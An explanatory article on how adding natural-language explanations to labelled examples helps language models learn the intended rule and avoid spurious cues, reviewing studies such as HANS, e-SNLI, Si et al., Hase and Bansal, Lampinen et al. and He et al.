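# Adding natural-language explanations to examples to convey the intended rule

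## What a few labelled examples leave undecided

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. People often teach it a task by showing it a few inputs with their correct answers. Whoever picks these examples has a rule in mind, but a few examples usually fit several rules, and the model may learn a different one. Its answers will then be correct only on inputs where the two rules give the same answer. Adding natural-language explanations to the examples, a sentence or two on why each answer is right, is meant to prevent this.

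Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, built a training set for sorting social media posts into offensive and not offensive. From a larger collection, they picked 500 offensive posts that all mention a username (an @ sign and a name) and 500 inoffensive posts that don't. The rules "posts with offensive content are offensive" and "posts with an @ are offensive" both fit all 1,000 posts. They disagree only on kinds of post that the training data lack, such as the inoffensive "@AnonymousCookie I can't wait to see the new planet of the apes".

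The table below shows two posts as they might appear in such data. The first is a sample from Ludan and colleagues' paper, and the second is invented.

| Post | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| @TheHout I'm not sexist, but women just shouldn't be sports announcers. | Offensive | This post implies that women are not competent. |
| Finally fixed my bike, off to the lake tomorrow. | Not offensive | This post does not imply anything offensive. |

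Ordinary training data have only the first two columns. From those, a reader cannot tell whether the first post counts as offensive because of its opinion of women or because it opens with an @. From the explanations in the third column, the reader learns that the answer depends on what a post implies about people. The reader can also guess that the @ is irrelevant, since neither explanation mentions it, but no explanation rules it out. A model may not reason the same way. For this cue, explanations lowered the correlation between the @ sign and the answers of GPT-3 (OpenAI's model of 2020) only from 0.991 to 0.915.

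A *demonstration* is an input shown to the model with its correct answer, in a prompt or in training data. The *intended rule* is the way of getting from input to answer that the demonstrations are meant to teach, in this case the rule about offensive content. The @ is a *spurious cue* because it goes with the answer in the demonstrations but does not make the answer right. A rule that relies on such a cue is a *shortcut*. An *explanation* is free text added to a demonstration to give the reason its answer is right. Many researchers call it a rationale or an NLE (natural language explanation).

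A model can learn from demonstrations in two ways. In *in-context learning*, the user puts them in the prompt, and the model learns the task from them without changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *fine-tuning*, a developer trains an already trained model further on the demonstrations, which changes its weights. In both cases, an ordinary test will miss a shortcut if the test inputs contain the same cue as the demonstrations. Researchers therefore build *adversarial test sets* of inputs on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, which would include the harmless post about the film.

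### Natural language inference and the word-overlap shortcut

Most of the experiments on explanations use a task called natural language inference. The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, which is called entailment. If a man is leaning over a pickup truck, he is touching a truck, so that pair is an entailment. An adult holding a stick is not empty-handed, so the hypothesis that the adult is empty-handed is a contradiction. A woman standing behind a child on a swing may or may not be the child's mother, so the hypothesis that she is the mother is neutral. Some experiments merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

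One shortcut for this task is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 pairs in MNLI, a standard training set, that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they look, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

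The same researchers built an adversarial test set, HANS. In one example, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but the hypothesis does not follow. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, one of the strongest language models of its day. All four did well on MNLI's own test set, but they mostly scored below 10% on the HANS items where the shortcut fails, with chance at 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that simply swaps subject and object.

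Those models date from 2019. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) prompted five newer models with eight demonstrations and no explanations. Accuracy on HANS ranged from 54.0% (Mistral 7B) to 72.4% (GPT-3.5-turbo). These scores cover the whole test set, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for the misleading items alone. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50% on HANS as McCoy and colleagues built it.

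Prompted models may also be less prone to such shortcuts. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) compared fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a model of BERT's type, with LLaMA and Alpaca models that only saw demonstrations in the prompt. Both groups got demonstrations from ordinary datasets with known spurious cues and then faced adversarial tests of inference, paraphrase recognition and question answering. The prompted models' performance fell much less. This is a reason not to assume that results from fine-tuning apply to prompting, though the cause of the difference is uncertain. The prompted models were also far larger, and a few demonstrations from an ordinary dataset may show a cue only faintly, whereas in the username data the cue matches the label every time.

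### Explanations, instructions, chains of thought and highlights

An instruction states the rule once for all inputs, such as "Label a post offensive if it demeans people." An explanation gives the reason for the answer in one demonstration. The distinction is less clear when every demonstration with the same answer has the same explanation. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used such explanations in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. After each review that ended in an exclamation mark, they wrote "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1", and after each of the others they wrote a matching explanation about a period. Together, the two amount to an instruction. It still seems fair to call them explanations, since each states a fact about the review it follows.

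A chain of thought is a series of steps that a model works out before it gives its answer. An explanation can come after the answer, and a person can write one for an answer that nobody doubts. He et al. treat the two as similar concepts, and they do overlap in some set-ups. For example, "This post does not imply anything offensive" is an explanation when somebody attaches it to a demonstration. When a model fine-tuned on such sentences writes it about a new post before answering, the sentence serves as a very short chain of thought.

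Highlighting words in the input shows which ones matter but not how they matter. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) imagine a model that justifies an answer by picking out the words *person*, *woman*, *mountain* and *outdoors*. A reader couldn't tell from those words whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman. A sentence that merely strings the highlighted words together, such as "offensive because of 'women' and 'shouldn't'", is a borderline case because it has the grammar of an explanation but hardly more content than the highlight.

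### The e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues made the first large set of human-written explanations for natural language inference, which *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) describes as the first significant step towards explainable inference. They started from SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises in SNLI are image captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each label (*NILE*, 2020). That procedure left spurious cues. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. In earlier work that Camburu and colleagues cite, a network given only the hypothesis still got 67% of the labels right.

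The researchers hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write the explanations. Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered for the label, and wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. The explanation also had to contain other words, so that it would spell out the link between the highlighted ones. For an entailment, it had to cover everything in the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain; for the other two labels, one good reason was enough. The researchers also asked for sentences that make sense on their own, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to a remark about what cannot be inferred.

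The researchers used checks in the browser to block copies of the premise or hypothesis, and later searched for explanations that only inserted the two sentences into a template ("just because … doesn't mean …"). They collected new explanations to replace these, which made up 11% of the total. Every training pair has one explanation, and every validation or test pair has three. From a graded sample of 1,000, they estimated an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailments, where workers often gave only part of the reason.

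They also ran a small test that is relevant to the username problem. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of the first 100 test labels right but only about 7 of the explanations, so the cues that reveal a label don't also reveal the reason for it. The gap probably overstates this, because the networks of 2018 wrote poor explanations anyway. Even a similar network that saw both sentences correctly explained only about a third of the labels it got right.

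### Which of the fitting rules a model picks

When two rules fit the demonstrations equally well, a model does not choose between them at random. Si and colleagues measured which rule a model favours, using two rules, h₁ and h₂, that each assign every input a 0 or a 1. The first follows the label that the dataset exists for, such as whether a review is positive. The second follows some other feature, such as whether the review ends in an exclamation mark. The prompt holds 16 demonstrations, eight for each answer, and h₁(x) = h₂(x) on all of them. The answers are bare digits, which give no hint of the task. The model then labels 1,200 new inputs on which h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). Its accuracy on each rule is the share of these inputs where its answer matches that rule. Every answer matches exactly one rule, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. A score of 50% means that the model either favours neither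 rule or is guessing, and this measure cannot distinguish the two.

The experiments date from January 2023 and cover two versions of GPT-3: davinci, the plain model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. On reviews, averaged over the rival features, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment on 97.3% of the inputs and davinci on 89.3%. On natural language inference, text-davinci-002 followed entailment on 66.1% of the inputs and davinci on only 31.9%. When the rival feature was word overlap, davinci followed overlap on 69.5% of the inputs. On toxic comments, the task closest to the offensive posts, both models followed toxicity on about 46% of the inputs, close to an even split. Si and colleagues could not explain how such leanings arise from a model's earlier training.

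They then tried four separate changes to the prompt to push the models towards one rule or the other. These were an instruction at the start, a template explanation between each input and its answer, label words that hint at the rule ("positive" and "negative" in place of 1 and 0), and 16 new demonstrations that show which rule is intended, because the two rules disagree on half of them. The figures below are averages over datasets and features. The first row gives accuracy on the intended rule in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

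| Change to the prompt | Towards h₁, davinci | Towards h₁, text-davinci-002 | Towards h₂, davinci | Towards h₂, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Telling label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Demonstrations that settle it | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

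The columns for h₁ leave out the reviews, where both models already followed sentiment. Explanations helped text-davinci-002 most when the intended rule was the unusual one. The clearest example is punctuation against sentiment. Without help, text-davinci-002 followed the punctuation rule on 0.9% of the inputs. Eight demonstrations that contradicted the sentiment rule raised that to 2.0%, an instruction to 15.6%, and explanations to 49.5%. This is a big effect, but the model still followed sentiment about half the time.

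Results for other features don't support a general ranking of the methods. An instruction got text-davinci-002 to sort reviews by source (films or restaurants) 98.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% for explanations. When word overlap was the intended rule, explanations raised the model's rate only from 39.2% to 42.3%, and they lowered davinci's from 69.5% to 50.0%. The researchers suspect that the models have trouble recognising overlap, in which case an explanation that names it would help little. In the toxicity data, the appendix prints the same explanation for both answers under the capital-letters rule, that the comment contains an upper-case word. This may be a misprint, but capitals are also the only toxicity feature on which explanations barely changed text-davinci-002's rate (51.2% to 52.0%), while on every other they brought it to between 88% and 96%.

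The explanations gave the model more information about the demonstrations, as an instruction did, but they also led it to write a sentence of the same form about each test input before answering. This makes the gains harder to interpret.

Both versions of GPT-3 are long out of date, and no repeat of the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. Newer work without explanations suggests that ambiguous demonstrations still reduce accuracy. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares sets of two, four or eight demonstrations drawn either from a pool of pairs that fit several rules or from a pool that identifies a single rule. The second pool gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally grew with the number of demonstrations, so adding more ambiguous demonstrations does not replace choosing informative ones. Models do make some use of informative demonstrations. In *How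 Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), prompts held two ambiguous demonstrations for every unambiguous one, and the models' attention, which weights the parts of the input, shifted towards the unambiguous ones.

Stronger models also infer more of what a prompt leaves open. In *MatheMagic* (2025), where the task is to work out altered rules of arithmetic from examples alone, GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples, while two small Qwen2.5 models showed no clear improvement with more examples. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) studies requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of them, more than Llama 3.3 70B did. But across the models tested, accuracy on a requirement was on average 22.6% lower when the prompt did not state it.

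## Three ways an explanation could change the rule a model learns

The gains that Si and colleagues found could have come from the information in the explanations or from having the model write a sentence before each answer. Fine-tuning on explanations adds a third possibility, because learning to write them changes the model's weights. The three mechanisms can work together, but they should produce different results when an experimenter swaps the explanations around, puts them after the answer or uses a smaller model.

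### Evidence about the rule

People usually explain an answer by stating the rule they used to reach it, so an explanation is evidence about that rule. Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability given new data, can be used to roughly estimate how much one explanation should count.

Suppose that only two rules could lie behind the labels in the username data of Ludan and colleagues. At the start, the model gives the username rule a probability of 0.8 and the intended rule, about offensive content, a probability of 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) The odds of the intended rule are therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. New data change them as follows:

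odds after the data = odds before × p(data | intended rule) / p(data | username rule)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a demonstration from the skewed training set it is 1, because both rules give the post the same label. Even 1,000 such demonstrations leave the odds unchanged, provided that the choice of posts gives no hint of the rule. An explanation such as "This post implies that women are not competent" shifts the odds toward the intended rule, because somebody who labels posts by their content might well write it, while somebody who only looks for an @ would have little reason to. The table is based on the assumption that each explanation is ten times as likely under the intended rule.

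| What the model has seen | Odds of the intended rule | Probability of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 skewed demonstrations | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The same and one explanation | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| The same and two independent explanations | 25 | 0.96 |

Theoretical work on prompting uses the same kind of calculation. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) treats a prompt as evidence about an unknown task, with one likelihood factor for the instruction and one for each demonstration. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, an instruction repeated word for word contributes only one factor, while independent paraphrases contribute one each. The same ought to hold for explanations, so one sentence pasted under 500 offensive posts should count as a single piece of evidence.

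Even independent evidence may shift the odds less than it does in the table. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models in-context learning as a process in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If the second explanation multiplied the odds by 3.2 instead of ten (half the effect on a logarithmic scale), the final probability of the intended rule would be 0.89 instead of 0.96.

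The punctuation experiment of Si and colleagues allows a rough check. Explanations raised the result from 0.9% to 49.5%, which is about a hundredfold increase in the odds, from 0.009 to 0.98. The prompt contained only two different explanations, each repeated eight times. With a ratio of ten per explanation, two independent explanations would multiply the odds by a hundred, while sixteen would multiply them by 10¹⁶. The close match with two is luck, since the ratio of ten was invented. A share of answers is also not the probability of a rule, because a model that always acted on the likelier rule would jump from 0% to 100%. Still, the result fits the idea that repeating a template adds little.

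This mechanism can work even when some explanations are attached to the wrong examples. Suppose the sentence about women's competence is attached to an offensive post that insults somebody's religion. It describes that post wrongly, but it still suggests that whoever wrote the explanations was judging what posts imply about people. If the sentence were still three times as likely under the intended rule as under the other, it would raise the intended rule's probability from 0.20 to 0.43. A correctly placed sentence such as "This post belongs with the other offensive ones" would provide no evidence, because it fits both rules equally well.

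### Text written before the answer

An explanation may also help because the model writes one of its own about the new input and then answers in the light of it. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, describe this with a standard formula from statistics, in which the explanation is a latent variable, one that the data do not show directly. For explanations made of text, it is a sum:

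p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(y | r, x) · p(r | x)

Here x is the input, y an answer and r an explanation. The factor p(r | x) is the probability that the model writes explanation r given the input, and p(y | r, x) is the probability that it answers y given both the input and that explanation. Multiplying the two and summing over all possible explanations gives the overall probability of the answer.

Take the harmless post about the film, which contains an @. Suppose a model that answers directly calls it "not offensive" with probability only 0.1. A second model writes an explanation first. With probability 0.8 it writes that the post implies nothing offensive, and with probability 0.2 that the post demeans somebody. After the first explanation it answers "not offensive" with probability 0.95, and after the second with probability 0.05. The second model therefore answers correctly with probability 0.95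 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

Little or none of the gain remains if either factor goes wrong. If the @ also influences the explanation, so that the model writes the accurate explanation with a probability of only 0.1, the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.14. If the model writes an accurate explanation but ignores it and bases its answer on the @, the probability of the correct answer stays at 0.1.

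A spurious cue may have less influence on an explanation than on an answer. In the skewed data, the @ perfectly predicts the answer, which is one of two words, but it can't supply the specific detail about the post that an explanation has to mention. The small test by Camburu and colleagues also suggests this, since cues that gave away the label rarely gave away the explanation. However, the @ can still influence the choice between "implies nothing offensive" and some accusation, and in the username data that choice is nearly the whole decision.

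In practice, a model writes one explanation and bases its answer on it, rather than adding up all possible explanations, so a single bad explanation can lead to a wrong answer. Honda and Oka also object that ordinary demonstrations explain only the correct answer, which they think ties the model to a narrow range of explanations. These work well on inputs like the demonstrations but less well on inputs designed to differ from them. Their method therefore includes an explanation for every possible label in each demonstration, and the model explains every label for a new input before choosing one.

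### An extra training signal

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. In ordinary fine-tuning, only the answer counts towards the loss. With explanations, the model has to predict them too:

loss = loss on the answer + λ × loss on the explanation

The number λ sets how much the explanation counts in training. If every token (a word or piece of a word) counts equally, a twelve-token explanation and a one-token answer give thirteen terms in the training loss, and twelve of them come from the explanation, so the model is trained mostly on the explanation.

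Training a network to predict explanations can improve its answers. To predict "This post implies that women are not competent", the network needs internal features that represent what the post says about whom, and it can use the same features to answer. Predicting more text may also act as regularisation, which keeps the network from settling on weights that fit the training labels but little else. But a small network may use too much of its capacity on the wording of explanations and get worse at answering. Ludan and colleagues, who treat human-written explanations only as "an additional training signal", found that explanations can reduce accuracy, especially in smaller models. They suspect a different cause: small models write poor explanations and then base their answers on them.

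Training on an explanation is mathematically close to the Bayesian calculation, because lowering the loss on the explanation moves the model towards weights that make the explanation probable. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, illustrate the overlap with a student who estimates the slope of a line from data points and a prior belief. A teacher can bring the student to any slope either by adding one more data point or by changing the prior.

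The Bayesian calculation assumes that one rule produced both the answer and the explanation, but the loss doesn't require the network to use the same rule for both. The network could learn to write explanations based on the content of a post and answers based on the @, and its loss on the skewed training set would be no higher.

### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Content of the explanation | Place before or after the answer | Size of the model |
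|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the rule | It must fit the intended rule better than the shortcut. Moved to another example with the same answer, it keeps part of its effect. | Little difference | Larger models understand explanations better but may need them less. |
| Text written before the answer | The model must write an explanation that is right for the new input and then use it. | No effect on the answer if the explanation comes after it | Larger models gain more because they write better explanations. |
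| Extra training signal | To build useful features, it must relate to the input. As mere regularisation, even unrelated text could help. | Little difference | Smaller models are more likely to lose accuracy on the answer. |

The best way to tell the mechanisms apart is by whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. An explanation that the model writes after answering cannot have helped with that answer, so any remaining benefit must come from the explanations in the demonstrations or from changes to the weights. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a benefit from explanations placed after the answers would suggest that the demonstrations' explanations provide evidence about the rule.

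The effect of an explanation's content is harder to interpret. Experimenters can test whether meaning matters by pairing examples with the wrong explanations, but the result depends on how they mismatch them. Shuffling explanations among offensive posts leaves much of the evidence about the rule intact. Using explanations from a different task removes that evidence, but also teaches the model to write irrelevant text before it answers, so a drop in accuracy could come from the missing evidence or from the irrelevant text.

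Model size is the least useful clue to the cause, because a larger benefit in larger models would be consistent with all three mechanisms. Hase and Bansal also describe two opposing trends. As models store more knowledge, explanations add less new information, but as models get better at interpreting explanations, they can benefit more from a good one.

### A counting task whose explanations name the rule

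Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to find out when explanations help. Each input is a row of 20 whole numbers, and its label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. The two numbers to compare vary from row to row. For example, one row starts with 962 and 1, and its label is 1 because it contains more 80s than 40s. Its explanation is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). All rows with this explanation share the index 962. The 1 after the index in the row means that the first pair in the explanation, 80 and 40, decides the label. A 2 there would mean that the second pair, 17 and 27, decides it.

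The training set had 5,000 rows with 500 different indexes, so only ten rows shared each explanation. Without explanations, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, labeled about 62% of new rows correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose above 98% when a second model searched the training data for explanations that suited the new row and added them to RoBERTa's input. During training, a row never came with its own explanation, since new rows wouldn't have one either. Training on ten times as many rows without explanations raised accuracy to only 87.11%.

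This method uses the same sum as Honda and Oka, except that r comes from the training data rather than the model's own writing. It mainly tests whether a model can use information about the rule supplied in the input.

The advantage depended on how hard the rule was to find without help. When the data contained only a few different explanations, RoBERTa inferred the rules from the labels and did as well as when its input included the relevant numbers. It could also combine incomplete explanations. When each explanation listed only half the numbers, RoBERTa's accuracy still exceeded 98% if it got the right ones. Accuracy was around 92% when every number was off by a random amount of up to two.

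Another experiment comes closest to the username problem. The researchers arranged the training rows so that both pairs in an explanation always pointed to the same label, although only one pair decided it. In the test rows, the pairs agreed half the time. Accuracy was about 75%, as expected from a model that is always right when the pairs agree and right half the time when they don't. So the explanations helped RoBERTa find the four relevant numbers but not choose between the pairs. Explanations that listed only the deciding pair did no better. More surprisingly, these shorter explanations also failed when the pairs were uncorrelated in training, a setting where the full explanations gave more than 99% accuracy.

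Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model understands an explanation as people do. A person would take two extra numbers to mean "count these", but RoBERTa treated them as more of the same row. The ratio of ten in the Bayesian example depends on the model already knowing what kind of explanation goes with each rule. RoBERTa had to learn this during fine-tuning, and it couldn't do so from rows on which both pairs agree. In another test, the researchers added five to every number in the full explanations. RoBERTa could hardly use them with little training data, but with more it learned to interpret them correctly.

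Hase and Bansal suggest that large language models learn to interpret explanations during their original training. In a shorter version of their paper (2022), they add prompting to their scheme and treat it as inference about an unknown task. The results of Si and colleagues support this view. Every demonstration they used was also ambiguous, yet English explanations in the prompt moved text-davinci-002 a long way towards the intended rule. Part of that shift may have come from the sentence the model wrote before each answer.

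Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from the search for explanations on existing datasets. They tried e-SNLI and two datasets in which a model must name the relation between two things in a sentence, such as husband and wife. Across training sets of different sizes, accuracy changed by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points. On one of the relation datasets, doubling the training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by 1.28 points without any explanations.

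These results are evidence against using explanations to raise ordinary accuracy, but they give little evidence about whether explanations steer models away from shortcuts. The test sets came from the same sources as the training data, so a spurious cue would have worked in both, and a model that gave up a shortcut for the intended rule might not have scored any higher. The relation datasets also had only 169 and 203 explanations. Hase and Bansal cite several earlier studies in which training a model to write explanations did not improve its task performance. They find it possibly concerning that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without changing how it does the task.

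### Agents that learn to explain one of three matching features

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues tested the training signal more directly in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agent moves around a small room with four objects and gets a reward for walking onto the odd one out.

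In the experiment that resembles the username problem, the correct object differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn every reward with a rule based on any one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which rule it had learned.

Some agents also had to predict sentences about what they were doing. When an agent was next to an object, the sentence described the object. After a choice, the sentence gave the reason for the result, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". In this experiment the sentences mentioned only one of the three features, while the rewards stayed the same. The agents produced the sentences through a separate output that did not feed into their choices, and they received no explanations in the test,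 so any effect had to come from how training on the sentences changed the network.

| Feature | Share of choices without explanations | Share of choices after training to explain this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents preferred colour, the easiest feature to learn. When given explanations, they followed whichever feature the explanations mentioned, although the rewards did not favour it. The figures are averages over three training runs, but the differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

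To find the cause, the researchers used related tasks where the odd one out differed in only one feature, and that feature changed from episode to episode. In the same kind of room, agents with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents without them. In a three-dimensional version, where agents had a limited view, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%. When only the two easiest features (position and colour) ever mattered, explanations did not change how fast the agents learned.

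Extra material to predict was not enough by itself. Agents that predicted random explanations, unrelated to their room, did no better than agents without any, which is evidence against the idea that explanations merely regularise. Training the agents to reconstruct the whole image, which supplies much more information at each step, was not enough either. Sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to the agent's own actions slowed learning in the basic task and failed completely in a harder one, where the agent first had to find out by experiment which feature earned the reward. None of these comparisons used the version with three matching features, so they show what helps an agent learn a difficult rule and may not carry over to the choice between rules that fit equally well.

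Two research groups disagree about how best to use explanations. Hase and Bansal recommend putting them in the input and see little promise in training a model to write them. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations in the input didn't help their agents, and hurt performance when the agents also had to predict the explanations. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that an agent could then simply copy the explanation without learning anything about the task.

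The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the recommendations. RoBERTa received its explanations as input, so it could use them only if it learned what they meant, and its ambiguous training data gave it no way to do that. The agents had to produce their explanations, and an agent can't learn to say "red" at the right moments without representing colour. The same feature also came up in all the agents' explanations, whereas RoBERTa had to handle 500 different sets of numbers.

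Neither learner could understand its explanations at first. RoBERTa had learned English but was given lists of numbers, and the agents started with no language and learned it through many repetitions of similar sentences. A language model given explanations in English can use them from the first demonstration, so the failures with explanations as input are weak evidence against putting explanations in prompts. The agents' success is more relevant to fine-tuning, but a language model already has many features for both the content of a post and the @. Training it to write explanations may therefore change which features its answer depends on less than it did for the agents.

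## Explanations in few-shot prompts and accuracy on adversarial inputs

He et al. tested explanations in few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of demonstrations, with five models on eight adversarial test sets. Seven are for natural language inference. The eighth, PAWS, is for paraphrase identification, in which the model decides whether two questions from Quora have the same meaning.

| Test set | What it contains |
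|---|---|
| HANS | Pairs with complete word overlap, of which only half are entailments |
| ISCS | Pairs that a simple classifier confidently mislabels because of the words in them |
| NaN | Pairs whose label depends on the negation of part of a clause |
| ST | Pairs with distractions, such as extra negations, spelling errors or nonsense phrases that lengthen the premise |
| PICD | SNLI test pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis |
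| PISP | MNLI pairs that go against a surface pattern usually found with their label |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to mislead existing models, in three rounds |
| PAWS | Pairs of questions with almost the same words but often different meanings |

Each prompt contained eight demonstrations, and the researchers ran every experiment four times, with new demonstrations each time. Most demonstrations came from e-SNLI. For ANLI, the researchers used its own training data, which includes explanations. For PAWS, they used QQP, an ordinary set of Quora question pairs. QQP has no explanations, so they wrote 32 themselves.

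These demonstrations come from ordinary data, unlike the skewed username set, so a model that follows a shortcut here probably learned it in earlier training. The experiment therefore tests whether explanations make a model more careful at a task it already knows. It gives weaker evidence about whether explanations determine which of two rules a model follows when both fit the demonstrations equally well.

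### One human explanation for each label

He and colleagues compared demonstrations without explanations, demonstrations with human explanations, and demonstrations that GPT-3.5-turbo had explained. The procedure for the last kind needs very little human writing:

1. The researchers chose one example of each label and a human explanation for it. That makes three explained examples for inference and two for paraphrases.
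2. They put these in a prompt that asks GPT-3.5 for a concise and precise reason why an example has its label.
3. They added a demonstration with its correct label, and GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation. They repeated this for every demonstration.
4. They put eight explained demonstrations in a new prompt, followed by a test input. The model under test then wrote an explanation and a label for that input.

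One of the three human examples for inference seems to be mislabelled. Its premise is "A man jumps off of his skateboard on the top of a cement ramp", its hypothesis is that a man jumps off a skateboard at the top of a ramp, and its label is neutral. The explanation given is that a man can jump off a skateboard without being at the top of a ramp, which is true, but the man in the premise is at the top of one. The procedure worked anyway, so it evidently doesn't need flawless examples.

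The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No explanations | Human explanations | Explanations by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 69.7 |

These averages include two ordinary test sets, SNLI and QQP, and count the three rounds of ANLI separately. GPT-3.5's explanations raised them by 3.3 to 7.3 points. The gains on the adversarial sets alone were larger, roughly 4 to 9 points.

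Human explanations lowered the average accuracy of Zephyr, Vicuna and Llama 2. On SNLI, whose examples resemble the demonstrations, human explanations improved all five models, by up to 6.1 points. On HANS, which is adversarial, they made four of the five worse, and Zephyr fell from 71.0% to 64.3%. Testing the prompts only on SNLI would not have revealed this drop.

Adding explanations generated by GPT-3.5 to the few-shot examples raised accuracy on HANS for every model, by 3.6 to 7.6 percentage points. The biggest gains were on PISP, where Mistral rose from 23.0% to 47.6% and GPT-3.5 from 51.2% to 75.5%. But Llama 2 dropped from 63.1% to 57.7% on ISCS, and Vicuna dropped from 67.1% to 61.6% on PICD, although Vicuna's results there varied widely between runs. On PAWS, GPT-3.5 improved from 42.9% to 54.0%, which is still close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

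He et al. attribute the poor results of human explanations to copying from the input. For the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", Zephyr had to recognise a contradiction. After demonstrations with human explanations, it wrote "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her", which restates the two sentences and gets the logic wrong. After demonstrations with GPT-3.5's explanations, it wrote that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Across the NaN set, Zephyr's explanations overlapped more with the input after demonstrations with human explanations than after those with GPT-3.5's.

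Copying may not fully explain the difference in performance, because some of the better-performing explanations are no more informative. For another NaN pair, Zephyr only called the hypothesis "a direct result of the premise" and named the label. Unlike a restatement of the input, though, such an explanation commits the model to a label before it answers. GPT-3.5's explanations were also not reliably better than human ones. Those it wrote without the human examples were long and helped less.

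The gain also depended on which model wrote the explanations. Over SNLI and the adversarial inference sets, Vicuna averaged 58.5% without explanations and 63.5% with explanations from GPT-3.5. When Vicuna wrote the explanations by the same procedure, its average was 60.3%, and its accuracy on HANS fell from 69.4% to 55.5%. Much of Vicuna's improvement therefore came from having a stronger model explain the demonstrations.

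Explanations made the source of the demonstrations matter less. On the first round of ANLI, GPT-3.5 without explanations scored 62.4% with demonstrations from ANLI and 52.6% with demonstrations from e-SNLI. With explanations, it scored 68.5% and 65.0%. This is useful because developers often can't get demonstrations that resemble the inputs a model will receive.

The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the tests, by giving them the first part of each test input to complete. The models reproduced fewer than 0.001% of the inputs word for word. GPT-3.5 may still have learned from collections of explanations such as e-SNLI during training, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

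### Demonstrations that resemble the test input

A common way to improve a prompt is to retrieve demonstrations similar to each test input from a large training set. He et al. tried three retrieval methods. The first compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The second, BM25, matches shared words. The third, Set-BSR, selects a varied set of demonstrations that together cover the input's content. None of the retrieved demonstrations had explanations, because explaining the whole training set would have been expensive.

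| Demonstrations | Zephyr, SNLI | Zephyr, adversarial | GPT-3.5, SNLI | GPT-3.5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrieved, no explanations | 67.1 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 61.4 |
| Not retrieved, explained by GPT-3.5 | 74.2 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 69.8 |
| Retrieved by embeddings | 77.0 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 58.1 |
| Retrieved by BM25 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 71.4 | 56.0 |
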